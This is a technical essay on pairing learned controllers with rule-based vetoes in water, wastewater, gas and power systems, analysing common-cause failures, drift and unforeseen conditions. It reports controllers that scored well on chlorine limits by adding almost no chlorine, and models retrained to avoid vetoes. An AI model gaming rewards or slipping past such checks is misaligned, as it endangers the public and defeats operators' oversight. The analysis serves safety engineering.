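Water utilities use pumps to lift treated water into elevated tanks. Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022), in *The Pump Scheduling Problem*, published three years of minute-by-minute data from a working utility and a simulator for training machine-learning models. The utility's staff choose between four pumps of different sizes and normally run one at a time. Its two tanks together hold 16,000 cubic metres when the water is 10 metres deep.

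In the simulator, the model receives the tank level, the town's consumption, the time of day, the month, its previous action and how long the pumps have run that day. It proposes running one of the four pumps or none.

The limits conflict. The utility wants at least 3 metres of water in the tanks for emergencies, which favours pumping. But frequent starts wear out the pumps, and the level has to drop during the day because water that stands too long loses quality. The training reward used by Donâncio and colleagues includes a penalty when the level goes below 3 metres and a bonus when it falls below 6 metres.

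Other researchers treat pressure similarly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) sets a lower pressure limit to give customers enough water and an upper limit to protect pipes and fittings, then combines both with pump efficiency in one weighted score. *PI-HydroGNN* subtracts a penalty for pressure violations from the reward. Penalties alone don't rule out violations, so the utility also needs a local controller at the pumping station to enforce the limits. Regardless of the model's output, this controller could block a pump from restarting too soon, stop all pumps when the tank is full, and start one when the water level drops to 3 metres.

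A check on pumps has to look further ahead than a check on switching. The tanks in the example hold 1,600 cubic metres per metre of depth. If the water is 5 metres deep and the town uses 1,200 cubic metres an hour, leaving the pumps off lowers the level by only 6 centimetres in five minutes, so a one-step check like Malik's would accept a proposal to leave them off. It could accept the same proposal every five minutes for two hours and 40 minutes, until only the 3-metre reserve was left. If the evening peak then exceeded what the pumps could deliver, the level would keep falling even with the pumps running. The check should therefore simulate the network through the next peak in demand.

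A rule-based check on pressures requires a hydraulic simulation, the equivalent of a power flow calculation for an electricity grid. The simulation finds flows that meet the demand at every junction and calculates how much pressure is lost in each pipe. Researchers often use EPANET, a simulator from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

Learned controllers are usually compared with simple level-based rules. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of simulated tasks, compares a learned controller with the default rules in a network's configuration file, which switch pumps according to the tank level. A utility could keep such rules as a fallback. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) describes a more cautious approach, in which operators receive the pump settings as recommendations.

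Filipe, Bessa and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station*, report both energy savings and limit violations. The station they studied, in Lisbon, has five pumps and a tank that is more dangerous full than empty. The existing controller holds the level near 6 metres by starting more pumps as the water rises. At 7.2 metres an alarm causes some of the wastewater to bypass part of the treatment, and at 8 metres the tank overflows. The level must also stay above 2.5 metres to protect the pumps.

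The learned controller varies the tank level using inflow forecasts. It can keep the tank fuller in dry weather, so the pumps lift the water a shorter distance, and lower the level before heavy inflow. Over 90 days it used 16.7% less electricity than the fixed-level controller and caused 97% fewer alarms at 7.2 metres. It is safest to treat this result as a simulation based on real data, although Filipe and colleagues call it a real case study. The station cannot run under both controllers at once, so unless they compared two different periods, at least one controller's results came from a model of the station. They had built such a model from the station's data to train the learned controller.

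### Chemical dosing at working plants

Treatment plants add a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle out. Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy, and the right dose changes with the condition of the river water.

South Korea's public water company, K-water, uses learned models to set chemical doses in live operation. The technology is in place at 43 plants, according to the company's own slides, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025). The system sorts incoming water into ten types by temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity, then predicts a dose and applies it automatically. It repeats its analysis every one to five minutes, whereas operators took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change. Notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government on K-water's Hwaseong plant describe human involvement in the dosing rates as minimal.

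Shin puts the savings at $6.79 million a year, of which $3.15 million comes from cheaper equipment inspections and only $1.94 million from chemicals and disinfection. An early project at Hwaseong cut chemical use by 4%. These are the company's own figures. Shin mentions no separate check that can block a dose, so the slides, like Swissgrid's account of its autopilot, give little detail on how to check such a system.

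A trial by the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT) came closer to checking a model's proposals before acting on them. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that seven machine-learning models predicted the coagulant dose every hour, and that the system tested each prediction in a virtual copy of the plant before using it in the real one. Over 12 weeks, the plant used 6.88% less chemical than with previous methods, and turbidity, a measure of cloudiness, stayed at or below 1 unit. The article doesn't report how many doses failed the virtual test, what happened when one did, or whether turbidity was measured before or after the filters. The trial therefore shows that such a system can run in a real plant, but not how much the virtual test contributed.

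When a rule-based check rejects a model's dose at a treatment plant, the plant can't simply stop the dosing pump, because untreated water would keep flowing. Keeping the last dose is better, but that dose may be far too low after a storm. A utility could use a table of doses that worked in similar conditions. K-water's operators consulted such a table before the change.

The check also has to account for the plant's operating mode. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) tested learned predictions on data from a drinking-water plant but did not control the plant. The plant alternates between producing water and backwashing, which cleans its filters with a reversed flow, so a limit that makes sense in one mode may be meaningless in the other. The paper also describes the plant's measurements as noisy and often incomplete.

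### Chlorine beyond the sensor

Chlorine protects the water after it leaves the plant, but it gradually disappears as it reacts with other substances. Suppose the concentration after t hours is

C(t) = C₀ × e^(−0.05t),

and the permitted range is 0.2 to 0.4 milligrams per litre. If water leaves the plant at 0.48, a sensor four hours away reads 0.39 and the check passes. A customer 24 hours away receives only 0.14.

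No dose at the plant can keep both places within the permitted range, because their concentrations differ by a factor of e^(0.05 × 20), or about 2.7, and the range only allows a factor of 2. The utility therefore has to add chlorine at booster stations along the way, and it needs measurements or a simulation for the places between sensors. Contamination makes this harder, because it can enter the pipes after the water has passed the last sensor.

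*Competitions and Challenges* (2025), from IJCAI, a leading AI conference, describes a contest to control chlorine in a simulated water network. Entrants controlled injection at five points while wastewater contaminated the network at times they did not know in advance. They received readings from two flow sensors and 17 chlorine sensors. The code that WaterFutures' *1st AI for Drinking Water Chlorination Challenge @ IJCAI-2025* provides places five of the chlorine sensors at the injection points, where readings reveal little about how much chlorine reaches distant customers.

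The organisers scored five entries on a simulated year. Two added no chlorine at all, which gave them perfect scores for cost and smooth operation, and a third added very little. The entry that used the most chlorine had the fewest violations of the chlorine limits and the lowest infection risk, 27% below that of the two that added none.

Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, found a different pattern on the same network. They tested controllers on one simulated three-day period and measured violations at the 17 sensors, so lower scores are better.

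| Controller in Monsia and colleagues' test | Violations of chlorine limits | Infection risk | Chlorine used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.3 mg/L | 0.114 | 5.160 | 1,296 |
| PPO | 0.114 | 5.160 | 3,637 |
| Evolved neural network, objectives added in stages | 0.463 | 3.627 | 484,300 |
| Constant 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 3.612 | 1,080,000 |
| Random doses up to 10,000 mg/L | 16.673 | 0.106 | 21,650,000 |

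The PPO controller had learned to add almost no chlorine, although training penalised too little chlorine five times as heavily as too much. It still scored well on the limits because the water already contained chlorine when it entered the network. The evolved controller had about 30% less infection risk but four times the violation score. A check that only enforced the limits at the sensors would have favoured the controllers that did least against contamination. Adding large amounts of chlorine would not solve the problem either, because chlorine forms by-products that studies have linked to cancer.

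### Delay between dose and reading

Suppose the nearest sensor is three hours downstream and reads 0.15, below the minimum of 0.2. At noon the model raises the dose by 0.01 milligrams per litre. Five minutes later the reading is still 0.15, so the model raises the dose again. By 15:00, when the first of the treated water arrives, it has done this 36 times. A check that rejects increases only when the reading is above 0.4 will have accepted all of them. Even if the model stops then, the reading will eventually reach

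0.15 + 36 × 0.01 = 0.51,

leaving out further decay. Nobody can remove the extra chlorine already in the pipes.

The check can avoid this by limiting the dose itself and tracking the chlorine that has not yet reached the sensor. Waiting a fixed three hours after every change is less reliable, because water moves faster when customers use more of it and could take much longer to reach the sensor at night.

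The EPANET simulator can estimate these travel times, but it was too slow for Monsia and colleagues to use throughout training. They trained a neural network to imitate it, using the past hour of data as input, and kept EPANET for the final tests. After further training, the network's predictions became much smoother than the real readings. Monsia and colleagues consider this helpful because it pushed the controllers toward even dosing. The smoothing would be dangerous in a check, because it can hide a short spike in chlorine.

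### Wastewater aeration

Wastewater plants blow air into their tanks for the bacteria that break down organic matter and nitrogen compounds. At the plant studied in *Incremental machine learning and genetic algorithm*, aeration used more than half of the electricity. The wastewater load rises and falls during the day, so a plant can easily supply too much air at some hours and too little at others.

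Some of the evidence comes from full-scale plants. The South Korean city of Guri reported that a trial at its sewage plant reduced the volume of air by 28% and chemical use by 14% compared with the period before installation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stable Water Quality Management and Energy Savings*. Weather and the strength of the sewage may also have changed between the two periods, so the system may not have caused all of the reductions. Isle Utilities' *Cutting Wastewater GHGs* describes substantial energy savings from a trial at a plant in Rennes, France, but Isle Utilities was involved in running the trial.

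*Real scale demonstration of digital twins based aeration control* automated a full-scale treatment process for nitrogen-rich wastewater. The controller was designed to keep the ratio of nitrite to ammonium steady, and the simulation of the plant that it used was more than 95% accurate by the study's own measure. The method calculates its decisions from a mathematical model and is only inspired by reinforcement learning, so the result applies only indirectly to learned models.

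An aeration check should set limits for ammonium in the outgoing water as well as oxygen in the tank. It also needs a minimum airflow that applies whatever the oxygen reading. Otherwise, a dirty probe that reads too high could lead the model to cut the air without triggering the check.

### Gas compressors and line pack

There is little published evidence on learned control of gas networks, and the control studies here use simulations. Compressors along a pipeline raise the pressure to keep the gas moving, and burn some of the gas to do so. Misra, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal compression in natural gas networks*, noted that operators of many pipelines simply relied on intuition and experience to set the compressors.

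A controller sets each compressor's ratio, the outlet pressure divided by the inlet pressure. *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation* (2026) simulates a network with pressure limits of 3 and 6 megapascals and maximum ratios of 1.35 and 1.40. Limits on individual compressors are not enough. If gas enters at 3.45 megapascals and passes through two compressors with those ratios, the outlet pressure is

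3.45 × 1.40 × 1.35 = 6.5 megapascals,

provided the pipe between them loses little pressure. Such losses are small when demand is low. Both compressors would obey their own limits and still put the pipe over its maximum, so the check has to simulate the network.

The study also replaces the minimum-pressure rule in its optimisation with a limit learned from simulations. Removing the equations for pressure loss in the pipes as well added at most two minimum-pressure violations at each tolerance tested. As with learned estimates of line loading, the chosen settings would still have to be checked against a fixed rule.

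The buffer in a gas network is line pack, the gas stored in the pipes. *Multi-Stage Linear Decision Rules for Stochastic Control of Natural Gas Networks with* (2021) models a pipe's line pack as proportional to the average of the pressures at its two ends. If the average pressure is 5 megapascals and must not fall below 4, the utility can use a fifth of the gas. If withdrawals exceed supply by 2% of the initial line pack each hour, the usable gas lasts ten hours.

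A controller that looks only a few hours ahead could save fuel by emptying this buffer and leave the next shift without one. The same study therefore requires the line pack to end the period no lower than it started. The average can also hide a local shortage, because pressure at a distant customer may fall to its minimum while there is still plenty of gas elsewhere. *Control of Line Pack in Natural Gas System* (Hyett, Pagnier and Alisse, 2023) reports simulations in which line pack and pressure drifted when the controller regulated flows and demand was uncertain.

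### Overpressure protection

Operators of local gas networks have much less time to react. On 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts and caused fires and explosions, though no AI was involved. Valves called regulators normally reduced the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to 0.5, according to ISHN's *NTSB mass natural gas blast occurred after system was over pressurized*.

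The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a crew had replaced a cast-iron main without moving the sensing lines that the regulators used to measure pressure. As the abandoned main lost pressure, the regulators opened further and let more gas into the pipes serving customers. A second set of regulators was supposed to provide protection, but Practical Engineering, an educational site, explains that both sets worked as designed and still let the gas through.

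According to ENR's *Feds pinpoint cause of deadly mass gas explosion*, the gas company's control centre received two high-pressure alarms but could not open or close any valves. A controller reported the problem to local staff at 16:06, and the first emergency call came five minutes later. The company had shut down the regulator by 16:30.

The NTSB recommended protecting low-pressure gas networks against any single operator error or equipment failure. A utility that lets a learned model set pressures needs at least that much protection. The last barrier should be a relief or shut-off valve that acts automatically, that the model cannot override, and that measures the pressure in the pipe currently supplying customers.

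## When the model and the checks fail together

A second layer of protection is attractive because the chances of failure multiply. An unsafe action reaches the equipment only if the learned model proposes it and the rule-based check then misses it:

chance of an unsafe action = chance of an unsafe proposal × chance that the check misses it.

If each chance is 1 in 1,000, the result is one unsafe action in a million proposals.

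Now suppose that 5% of the unsafe proposals come from bad data that also blinds the check, so that it misses all of them. Write p for the chance of an unsafe proposal, β for the share that comes from such data, and m for the chance that the check misses one of the others. The chance of an unsafe action becomes

p × (β + (1 − β) × m) = 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001),

or about 51 in a million. Engineers call one fault that disables both layers a common-cause failure. The gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley are an example, since a single replaced main defeated both sets of regulators.

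| Assumption | Unsafe actions per million proposals |
|---|---|
| No shared cause | 1 |
| 5% of unsafe proposals have a shared cause | 51 |
| Same, but the check misses a tenth as many of the others | 50 |
| Same as the second row, but the model makes half as many unsafe proposals | 25 |
| 1% of unsafe proposals have a shared cause | 11 |

Improving the check tenfold prevents only one of the 51 unsafe actions, while reducing the shared causes to 1% prevents 40. Ordinary tests can miss the problem because a simulator that gives the model and the check correct data can measure p and m but never produces the shared fault.

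### What the two layers share

The most obvious shared cause is a faulty sensor. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts is carrying 95, but its meter reads 20% low and shows 76. The model proposes moving another 15 megawatts onto the line. The check adds 15 to 76, gets 91 and accepts the proposal. The line ends up carrying 110.

Here the faulty meter also prompted the bad proposal. A model trained to relieve overloads selects lines with spare capacity, and this line seemed to have plenty. Errors that overstate a piece of equipment's capacity or understate its load therefore make the model more likely to propose using it. A meter that reads too high does less harm, because the model avoids the line and the check blocks actions that would have been safe.

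A faulty clock can also make both the model and the checks fail. To reject old readings, a check subtracts each reading's timestamp from the current time. If the same clock supplies both times and stops, every reading appears new. A fault in a shared server is easy to notice if it stops both programs, but hard to notice if the server keeps supplying them with old data.

It is harder to keep a model and its check from sharing engineers' assumptions than from sharing equipment. If the same team builds the training simulator and the check, and both ignore reactive power, the model can learn to overload lines in a way that the check doesn't detect. Rewriting the check in another programming language would not correct that omission.

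### State estimation

The model and the check often start from the same state estimate. Utilities don't have a meter at every point, and the readings they do have disagree slightly. A state estimator combines the readings with a model of the network, including which lines are in service, and calculates the voltages and flows that fit best. It typically minimises the sum, over all readings, of

((reading − calculated value) / typical error of the meter)²,

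so accurate meters count for more.

Suppose three lines meet at a substation. The meters show 100 megawatts arriving on line 1, 62 leaving on line 2 and 41 leaving on line 3. These readings have more power leaving than arriving, so at least one is wrong. If the meters are equally accurate and there are no losses, the best fit changes each reading by 1 megawatt, to 101, 61 and 40.

If the network model wrongly lists line 3 as out of service, the estimator has to set its flow to zero and make the flows on the other two equal. Its closest fit is 81 megawatts on each, 19 megawatts away from both readings. On a large network, the estimator may return an answer with a large mismatch like this one, or find no solution. Either way, the operator can see that something is wrong.

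A wrong answer that fits the readings is more dangerous. Suppose lines 2 and 3 lead to the same town, but line 3 takes a much longer route and normally carries only 1 or 2 megawatts. Line 3 is out of service, but the network model still lists it as available. The missing flow is no larger than the usual meter error, so the estimate still fits the readings. If the learned model proposes opening line 2, the simulation sends the town's power over line 3 and the check accepts the proposal, even though opening line 2 would cut off the town's supply.

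### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area of the United States and Ontario with about 50 million people. It involved no learned model, but several of the faults behind it could disable a model and its check together. The main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

MISO, the reliability coordinator for much of the Midwest, had a state estimator that normally ran every five minutes. At about 12:15 it produced a large mismatch because MISO's network model still showed an out-of-service line as in service. An analyst corrected the entry and had a good solution by 13:00. He had turned off the automatic trigger while looking for the problem, and he went to lunch without turning it back on.

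MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator still could not solve. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02, and its status did not reach the estimator automatically either. At 15:09 an operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service. The engineer kept trying until about 15:29, when PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, confirmed by phone that the line was out of service. The estimator and the N-1 studies that depend on it were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

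The investigators found in simulations that losing Stuart–Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout started. The line mattered because one wrong entry about it disabled a tool that could have warned that FirstEnergy was in danger. MISO considered the tool still under development.

Separately, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and unprocessed data piled up. The server running the software failed at 14:41. The system automatically moved the server's programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The backup server protected FirstEnergy against broken hardware but not against a software fault that moved with the program.

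Automatic messages alerted the IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarms were still frozen. The IT staff didn't tell the operators about the failures or ask whether the alarms were working again. Some control-room charts kept scrolling and drew a flat line at the last valid value. When other companies called about problems on the network, the operators relied on their outdated information and discounted the warnings. For over an hour, nobody in the control room understood that the computer systems had failed.

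FirstEnergy's own lines began tripping on overgrown trees after 15:05. After the first trip, its network no longer met the N-1 rule, but FirstEnergy did not routinely run the studies that would have shown this. By about 15:46, only disconnecting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. The loss of another line at 16:06 started the cascade, and protective relays spread it by disconnecting equipment to prevent damage.

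The software fault was only part of the cause. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reported that the bug was in a program of four million lines of code, but that the task force mostly blamed FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) likewise attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation.

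FirstEnergy's system generally continued to collect valid measurements, and neighbouring organisations continued to receive them. A check that read these measurements directly could have worked, but one that looked for active alarms would have found none and accepted the proposal. Even with good data, a check built on FirstEnergy's operating limits could have approved risky actions. The Task Force found that some of the utility's limits and assumptions were not accurate enough for safe operation.

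The failures at MISO and FirstEnergy had different technical causes, so their overlap was partly a coincidence. But failures are more likely to overlap when they go unnoticed for a long time. A tool that fails once a year and stays broken for four hours is unavailable for 24 times as long as one that fails equally often but takes ten minutes to repair.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

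Spare hardware works well because parts usually wear out at different times. The abstract of *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the benefit of spares doesn't automatically carry over to software, where failures come from design mistakes. Engineers hoped to solve this with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program independently and the system uses the majority answer. The predicted reliability gain depends on the programs failing independently.

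Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence problem. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

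Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

One pair shows how badly the multiplication can go wrong. Program 8 failed 323 times and program 20, from the other university, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they should have coincided about

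1,000,000 × 0.000323 × 0.000936 = 0.3 times.

Programs 8 and 20 failed together in 323 cases, which were all the cases where program 8 was wrong. This pair is extreme, and many other pairs never failed together. Two programs that fail on the same case may also give different wrong answers, which a comparison would reveal.

Some of the mistakes were easy for several programmers to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but rounding made them disagree in borderline cases. More than one programmer also forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

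Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, strongly criticized the experiment. They objected to the small problem, the limited testing and the lack of a prescribed development method, and said their own experiments had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics' main study counted identical faults and did not test whether failures were independent, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that involved one of the critics and also rejected independence.

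The reply is convincing on the statistics, but the critics were right that the programmers were students and the program was small. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other applications. They claimed that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume versions fail independently, not that it never works.

Testing also cannot easily establish that the model and the checks fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level. For example, aviation authorities in practice look for at most one critical failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years, by the rule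 of thumb for trials without a failure.

A learned model and a rule-based check differ more than two students' programs do, so they probably share fewer programming mistakes. They can still find the same situations difficult. Suppose that 1% of network states are difficult. In these states the model makes an unsafe proposal one time in ten, and the check misses one unsafe proposal in ten. Neither fails in the other states. Averaged over all states, each has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but together they allow

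0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 unsafe actions per million proposals,

not one. This happens without any shared fault. A network close to voltage collapse might be such a state, because it is rare in the training data and the power flow solver may struggle with it.

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program because language models have made code cheaper to produce. A second check is therefore cheaper too, but versions written by the same language model could contain the same misinterpretation of the specification.

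### Drift and change control

A model and a check that work well together at first can become less safe when the model, the check or the network changes. The utility may replace a transformer with a smaller one and leave the old limit in the check. After retraining, the model may adapt to the new flows while the rules stay the same.

Retraining can also expose a weakness in an unchanged check. Suppose the check's simulation underestimates flows by up to 3%, and the check accepts any simulated flow up to 98% of a line's limit. If the old model's proposals rarely put a line above 85%, the error does no harm. A new model that saves money by running lines up to a simulated 98% can push the real flow to about 101% of the limit, and the check will accept it. The check's miss rate therefore applies only to the model the utility tested it with.

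Training a model to avoid vetoes can make the statistics misleading. Suppose a model makes 1,000 unsafe proposals and the check cannot detect 50 of them. If retraining eliminates 90% of the detectable ones but none of the others, 95 + 50 = 145 remain. The model makes 86% fewer unsafe proposals and the veto rate falls, but the number of unsafe actions only drops from about 51 to 50.

Change control is supposed to catch such problems before a new version goes live. NERC's CIP-010 standard covers configuration changes and vulnerability assessments for computer systems important to the grid. Utilities test, approve and document changes, and compare them with a baseline, which is a record of the known configuration.

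Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells services in this field, warns in *AI Change Management for Utilities* that a vendor can update a model and alter its behaviour without changing the CIP-010 baseline, so the utility's change process might never examine the update. A vendor can also switch on a new feature in a product that the utility approved years ago, or an employee can connect an approved tool to a new data source. The article recommends starting with an inventory of AI tools and the data they use, and checking whether changes to models, prompts, data sources and permissions are tested and approved. It gives no figures for how often such changes go unnoticed.

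Change control for computers can also miss changes to the grid, such as a new transformer, because those changes may not alter any software. A utility could approve the model, the rules, the table of limits and the network model as one numbered set, and repeat the tests whenever any part changes. If the tests take two weeks, though, the utility can't put a newly trained model into service every week.

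### Remedies and their costs

Separate measurements address the shared cause directly. If the check has its own meters on the most important lines and they expose 80% of the shared errors, β falls from 5% to 1% and unsafe actions fall from 51 to 11 per million. In simulations in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), checks with independent evidence stopped far more unsafe requests than checks that shared a language-model agent's evidence, but they also rejected more of the safe ones.

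The extra meters cost money to install and maintain, and more equipment means more missing data. If each of two meters is unavailable 1% of the time, a check that needs both lacks a reading almost 2% of the time. Two meters can also disagree, and their readings alone don't show which is right. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. Utilities have no equally safe default, so they need a third source or an operator who can investigate. The meters must also be independent, because two meters on the same communication link can fail together.

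Plausibility tests are cheaper. A program can test whether the power entering a substation matches the power leaving it, whether a reading has changed faster than the equipment allows, and whether a value that should be live has stayed the same for ten minutes. The last test could have caught FirstEnergy's flat charts. For alarms, the system can send a test signal through the whole alarm system every few minutes and warn the operator if it doesn't appear on the screen. Checking that the alarm program is running on the server isn't enough, as FirstEnergy's restart showed.

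The main drawback is false alarms. Hassouna and colleagues used a simulated grid that produces 4,295 values at each step. A test that wrongly flags one value in 1,000 would raise about four false alarms per step. Looser thresholds reduce false alarms but let more errors through, and no threshold catches wrong readings that agree with one another.

A separately maintained network model can expose wrong limits and missing lines. One team might maintain the network model used for training while another builds the check's model from equipment records and site inspections. Software can compare the two, and engineers can visit the site where they disagree. This roughly doubles the maintenance work, and the comparison is useless if both teams copy from the same database. The utility must also update both models promptly, or many of the disagreements will only reflect updates that one team hasn't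 made yet.

Before giving a new model and check any authority, the utility can run them together on live data without sending commands to the equipment. The model makes proposals and the check accepts or vetoes them, while the existing controller or the operators continue to run the network. Engineers can then look for stale readings, unexpected proposals and differences between the simulation and later measurements. They should judge the results with evidence that the check did not use, because otherwise they may accept the same wrong estimate that the check relied on.

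Such a trial delays the benefits and takes up staff time. At one proposal every five minutes, 30 days produce 8,640 proposals. If none of them leads to an unsafe approval, the trial shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 2,900. Showing a rate below one in a million would take more than 28 years. A summer trial also gives little evidence about winter, and because nobody carries out the model's proposals, the network never enters the states its actions would create. A trial can therefore find fairly frequent faults, but utilities still need to look for rare shared faults by tracing the source of each piece of data and each limit.

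## Conditions the rules did not foresee

A check can also fail when its data are correct and its programs work as intended, because nobody wrote a rule for what is happening. Engineers can expose a shared fault by tracing data to their source, but they have no comparable method for finding a novel condition, which is a state of the network or its equipment that is not represented in the training data and that the rule writers did not foresee.

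### What a veto covers

A rule-based check is useful when a proposed action would lead to a network state that both breaks a rule and causes harm. If the state would cause harm without breaking any rule, the check accepts the proposal. The check can also block a harmless action, because a state can break a rule without causing harm.

Ordinary tests reveal little about harmful states outside V. Engineers submit proposals that break each rule and confirm that the check vetoes them, but a perfect score shows only that the program applies its rules correctly. To test the check on a harmful state outside V, someone must first think of that state, and could then write a rule for it.

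The Good–Turing estimate is a rough estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a utility has recorded 200 incidents and 12 of them were the only one of their kind, the chance is about 12/200, or 6%. The estimate assumes that the causes of incidents stay the same, which is doubtful on a network that is quickly adding solar plants and data centres. It also does not predict what the new incident will be.

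### How far physical limits reach

A rule can prevent a danger even if the engineer who wrote it did not foresee the cause. For example, a power line that sags too low above 75°C will do so whether the extra current comes from a heat wave, a cyberattack or a failed power station, so the same temperature limit applies in each case.

Simulations by Afrin and Ardakanian support this argument. Their repairs worked even under demand that the neural networks had not been trained on, because the power flow equations and the limits still applied.

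The argument works only if the rule limits the right quantity and the check uses an accurate value for it. Utilities often estimate a line's temperature from its current and the weather at a nearby station. A stretch of the line in a valley sheltered from the wind can be hotter than the estimate, and the check will not detect this.

Some hazards don't appear in the rules. For example, power can swing between two regions every few seconds while each current and voltage stays within its limits. A check that calculates a single steady state will miss the swings.

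Equipment can behave differently from its model. A simulation might represent a factory as a constant demand of 50 megawatts, while the real factory disconnects whenever the voltage dips.

A sequence of steps may be unsafe even if each step is safe by itself. Suppose the rules allow up to 435 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt network that uses reactors to lower the voltage, and disconnecting one reactor raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. Starting from 416 kilovolts, a controller could disconnect six reactors in turn and reach 434. Each step would pass the check, but the network would end up close enough to the limit that a small disturbance could push it over.

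Finally, the rules may leave no permitted action. Suppose a water utility has a full reservoir and may not let the water rise any further. It also may not release more than 400 cubic metres a second, because that would flood a village. If a storm brings in 500 cubic metres a second, the utility has to break one of the two rules.

Three disturbances on live grids show how such gaps arise. They involved fixed rules of the kind a utility might rely on to control a learned model, though none was a failure of such a model.

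### Solar inverters in California, 2016

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire reached a corridor of transmission lines in southern California and caused 15 short circuits, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). Protective equipment cleared all of them normally. The short circuit at 11:45 lasted about 42 milliseconds and did not cut off any solar plants, yet the region lost 1,178 megawatts of solar power.

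About 700 megawatts of this came from inverters that had detected a frequency below 57 hertz. The true frequency never fell below 59.867. An inverter works out the frequency from how quickly the voltage wave moves through its cycle. A short circuit can shift the wave suddenly, and an inverter that measures over a very short time can mistake the shift for a change in speed. For example, if the wave slips back by 3% of a cycle during a 10-millisecond measurement, the apparent frequency is

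60 − 0.03 / 0.01 = 57 hertz.

The inverters followed their rule, which was to disconnect within 10 milliseconds when they measured a frequency of 57 hertz or below. A real frequency that low would be an emergency, but the rule did not allow for a false reading during a short circuit. The wording of NERC's standard contributed to the problem. The standard was meant to keep plants connected through moderate disturbances, but its table listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 hertz, and many manufacturers took this as an order to disconnect at once.

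About 450 megawatts more of the lost output came from inverters that stop supplying current when the voltage falls below 90% or rises above 110% of nominal. Some manufacturers considered this compatible with the standard because the inverters remained connected, but the inverters took about two minutes to return to full output.

After the fire, the manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed with California's grid operator to have the inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency. A false reading caused by a 42-millisecond fault would be over long before then. NERC also recommended stating clearly that plants may disconnect outside the frequency limits but do not have to.

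The voltage problem was harder to fix. One manufacturer said about 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current during a voltage dip. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more disturbances in 2024, the largest of which cut solar and wind output by 1,046 megawatts. Protection systems again cleared every initial fault normally.

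A check that applies the N-1 rule could miss this danger. It would simulate the loss of the transmission line but leave the solar plants running, because its network model doesn't connect the two. Engineers could add the simultaneous loss of 1,200 megawatts of solar power to the simulation, but the right figure changes with the weather and the location of the fault. In NERC's simulations, a single fault could expose about 7,200 megawatts of inverters to a voltage below 90%.

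### Data centres in Virginia, 2024

At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. PJM places the event in the zone of Dominion, the utility that serves much of Virginia, though NERC's *Incident Review* does not name the state. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all from data centres.

Two automatic rules had interacted. The first reconnected the line after each fault, since many faults clear by themselves. It allowed three attempts at each end of the line. The two ends made their first attempt at the same time and their other two at different times, so there were five failed attempts. Together with the initial fault, these caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds.

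The second rule was in the data centres' own equipment. It typically counts voltage dips and switches the site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025), a set of slides for NERC, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy.

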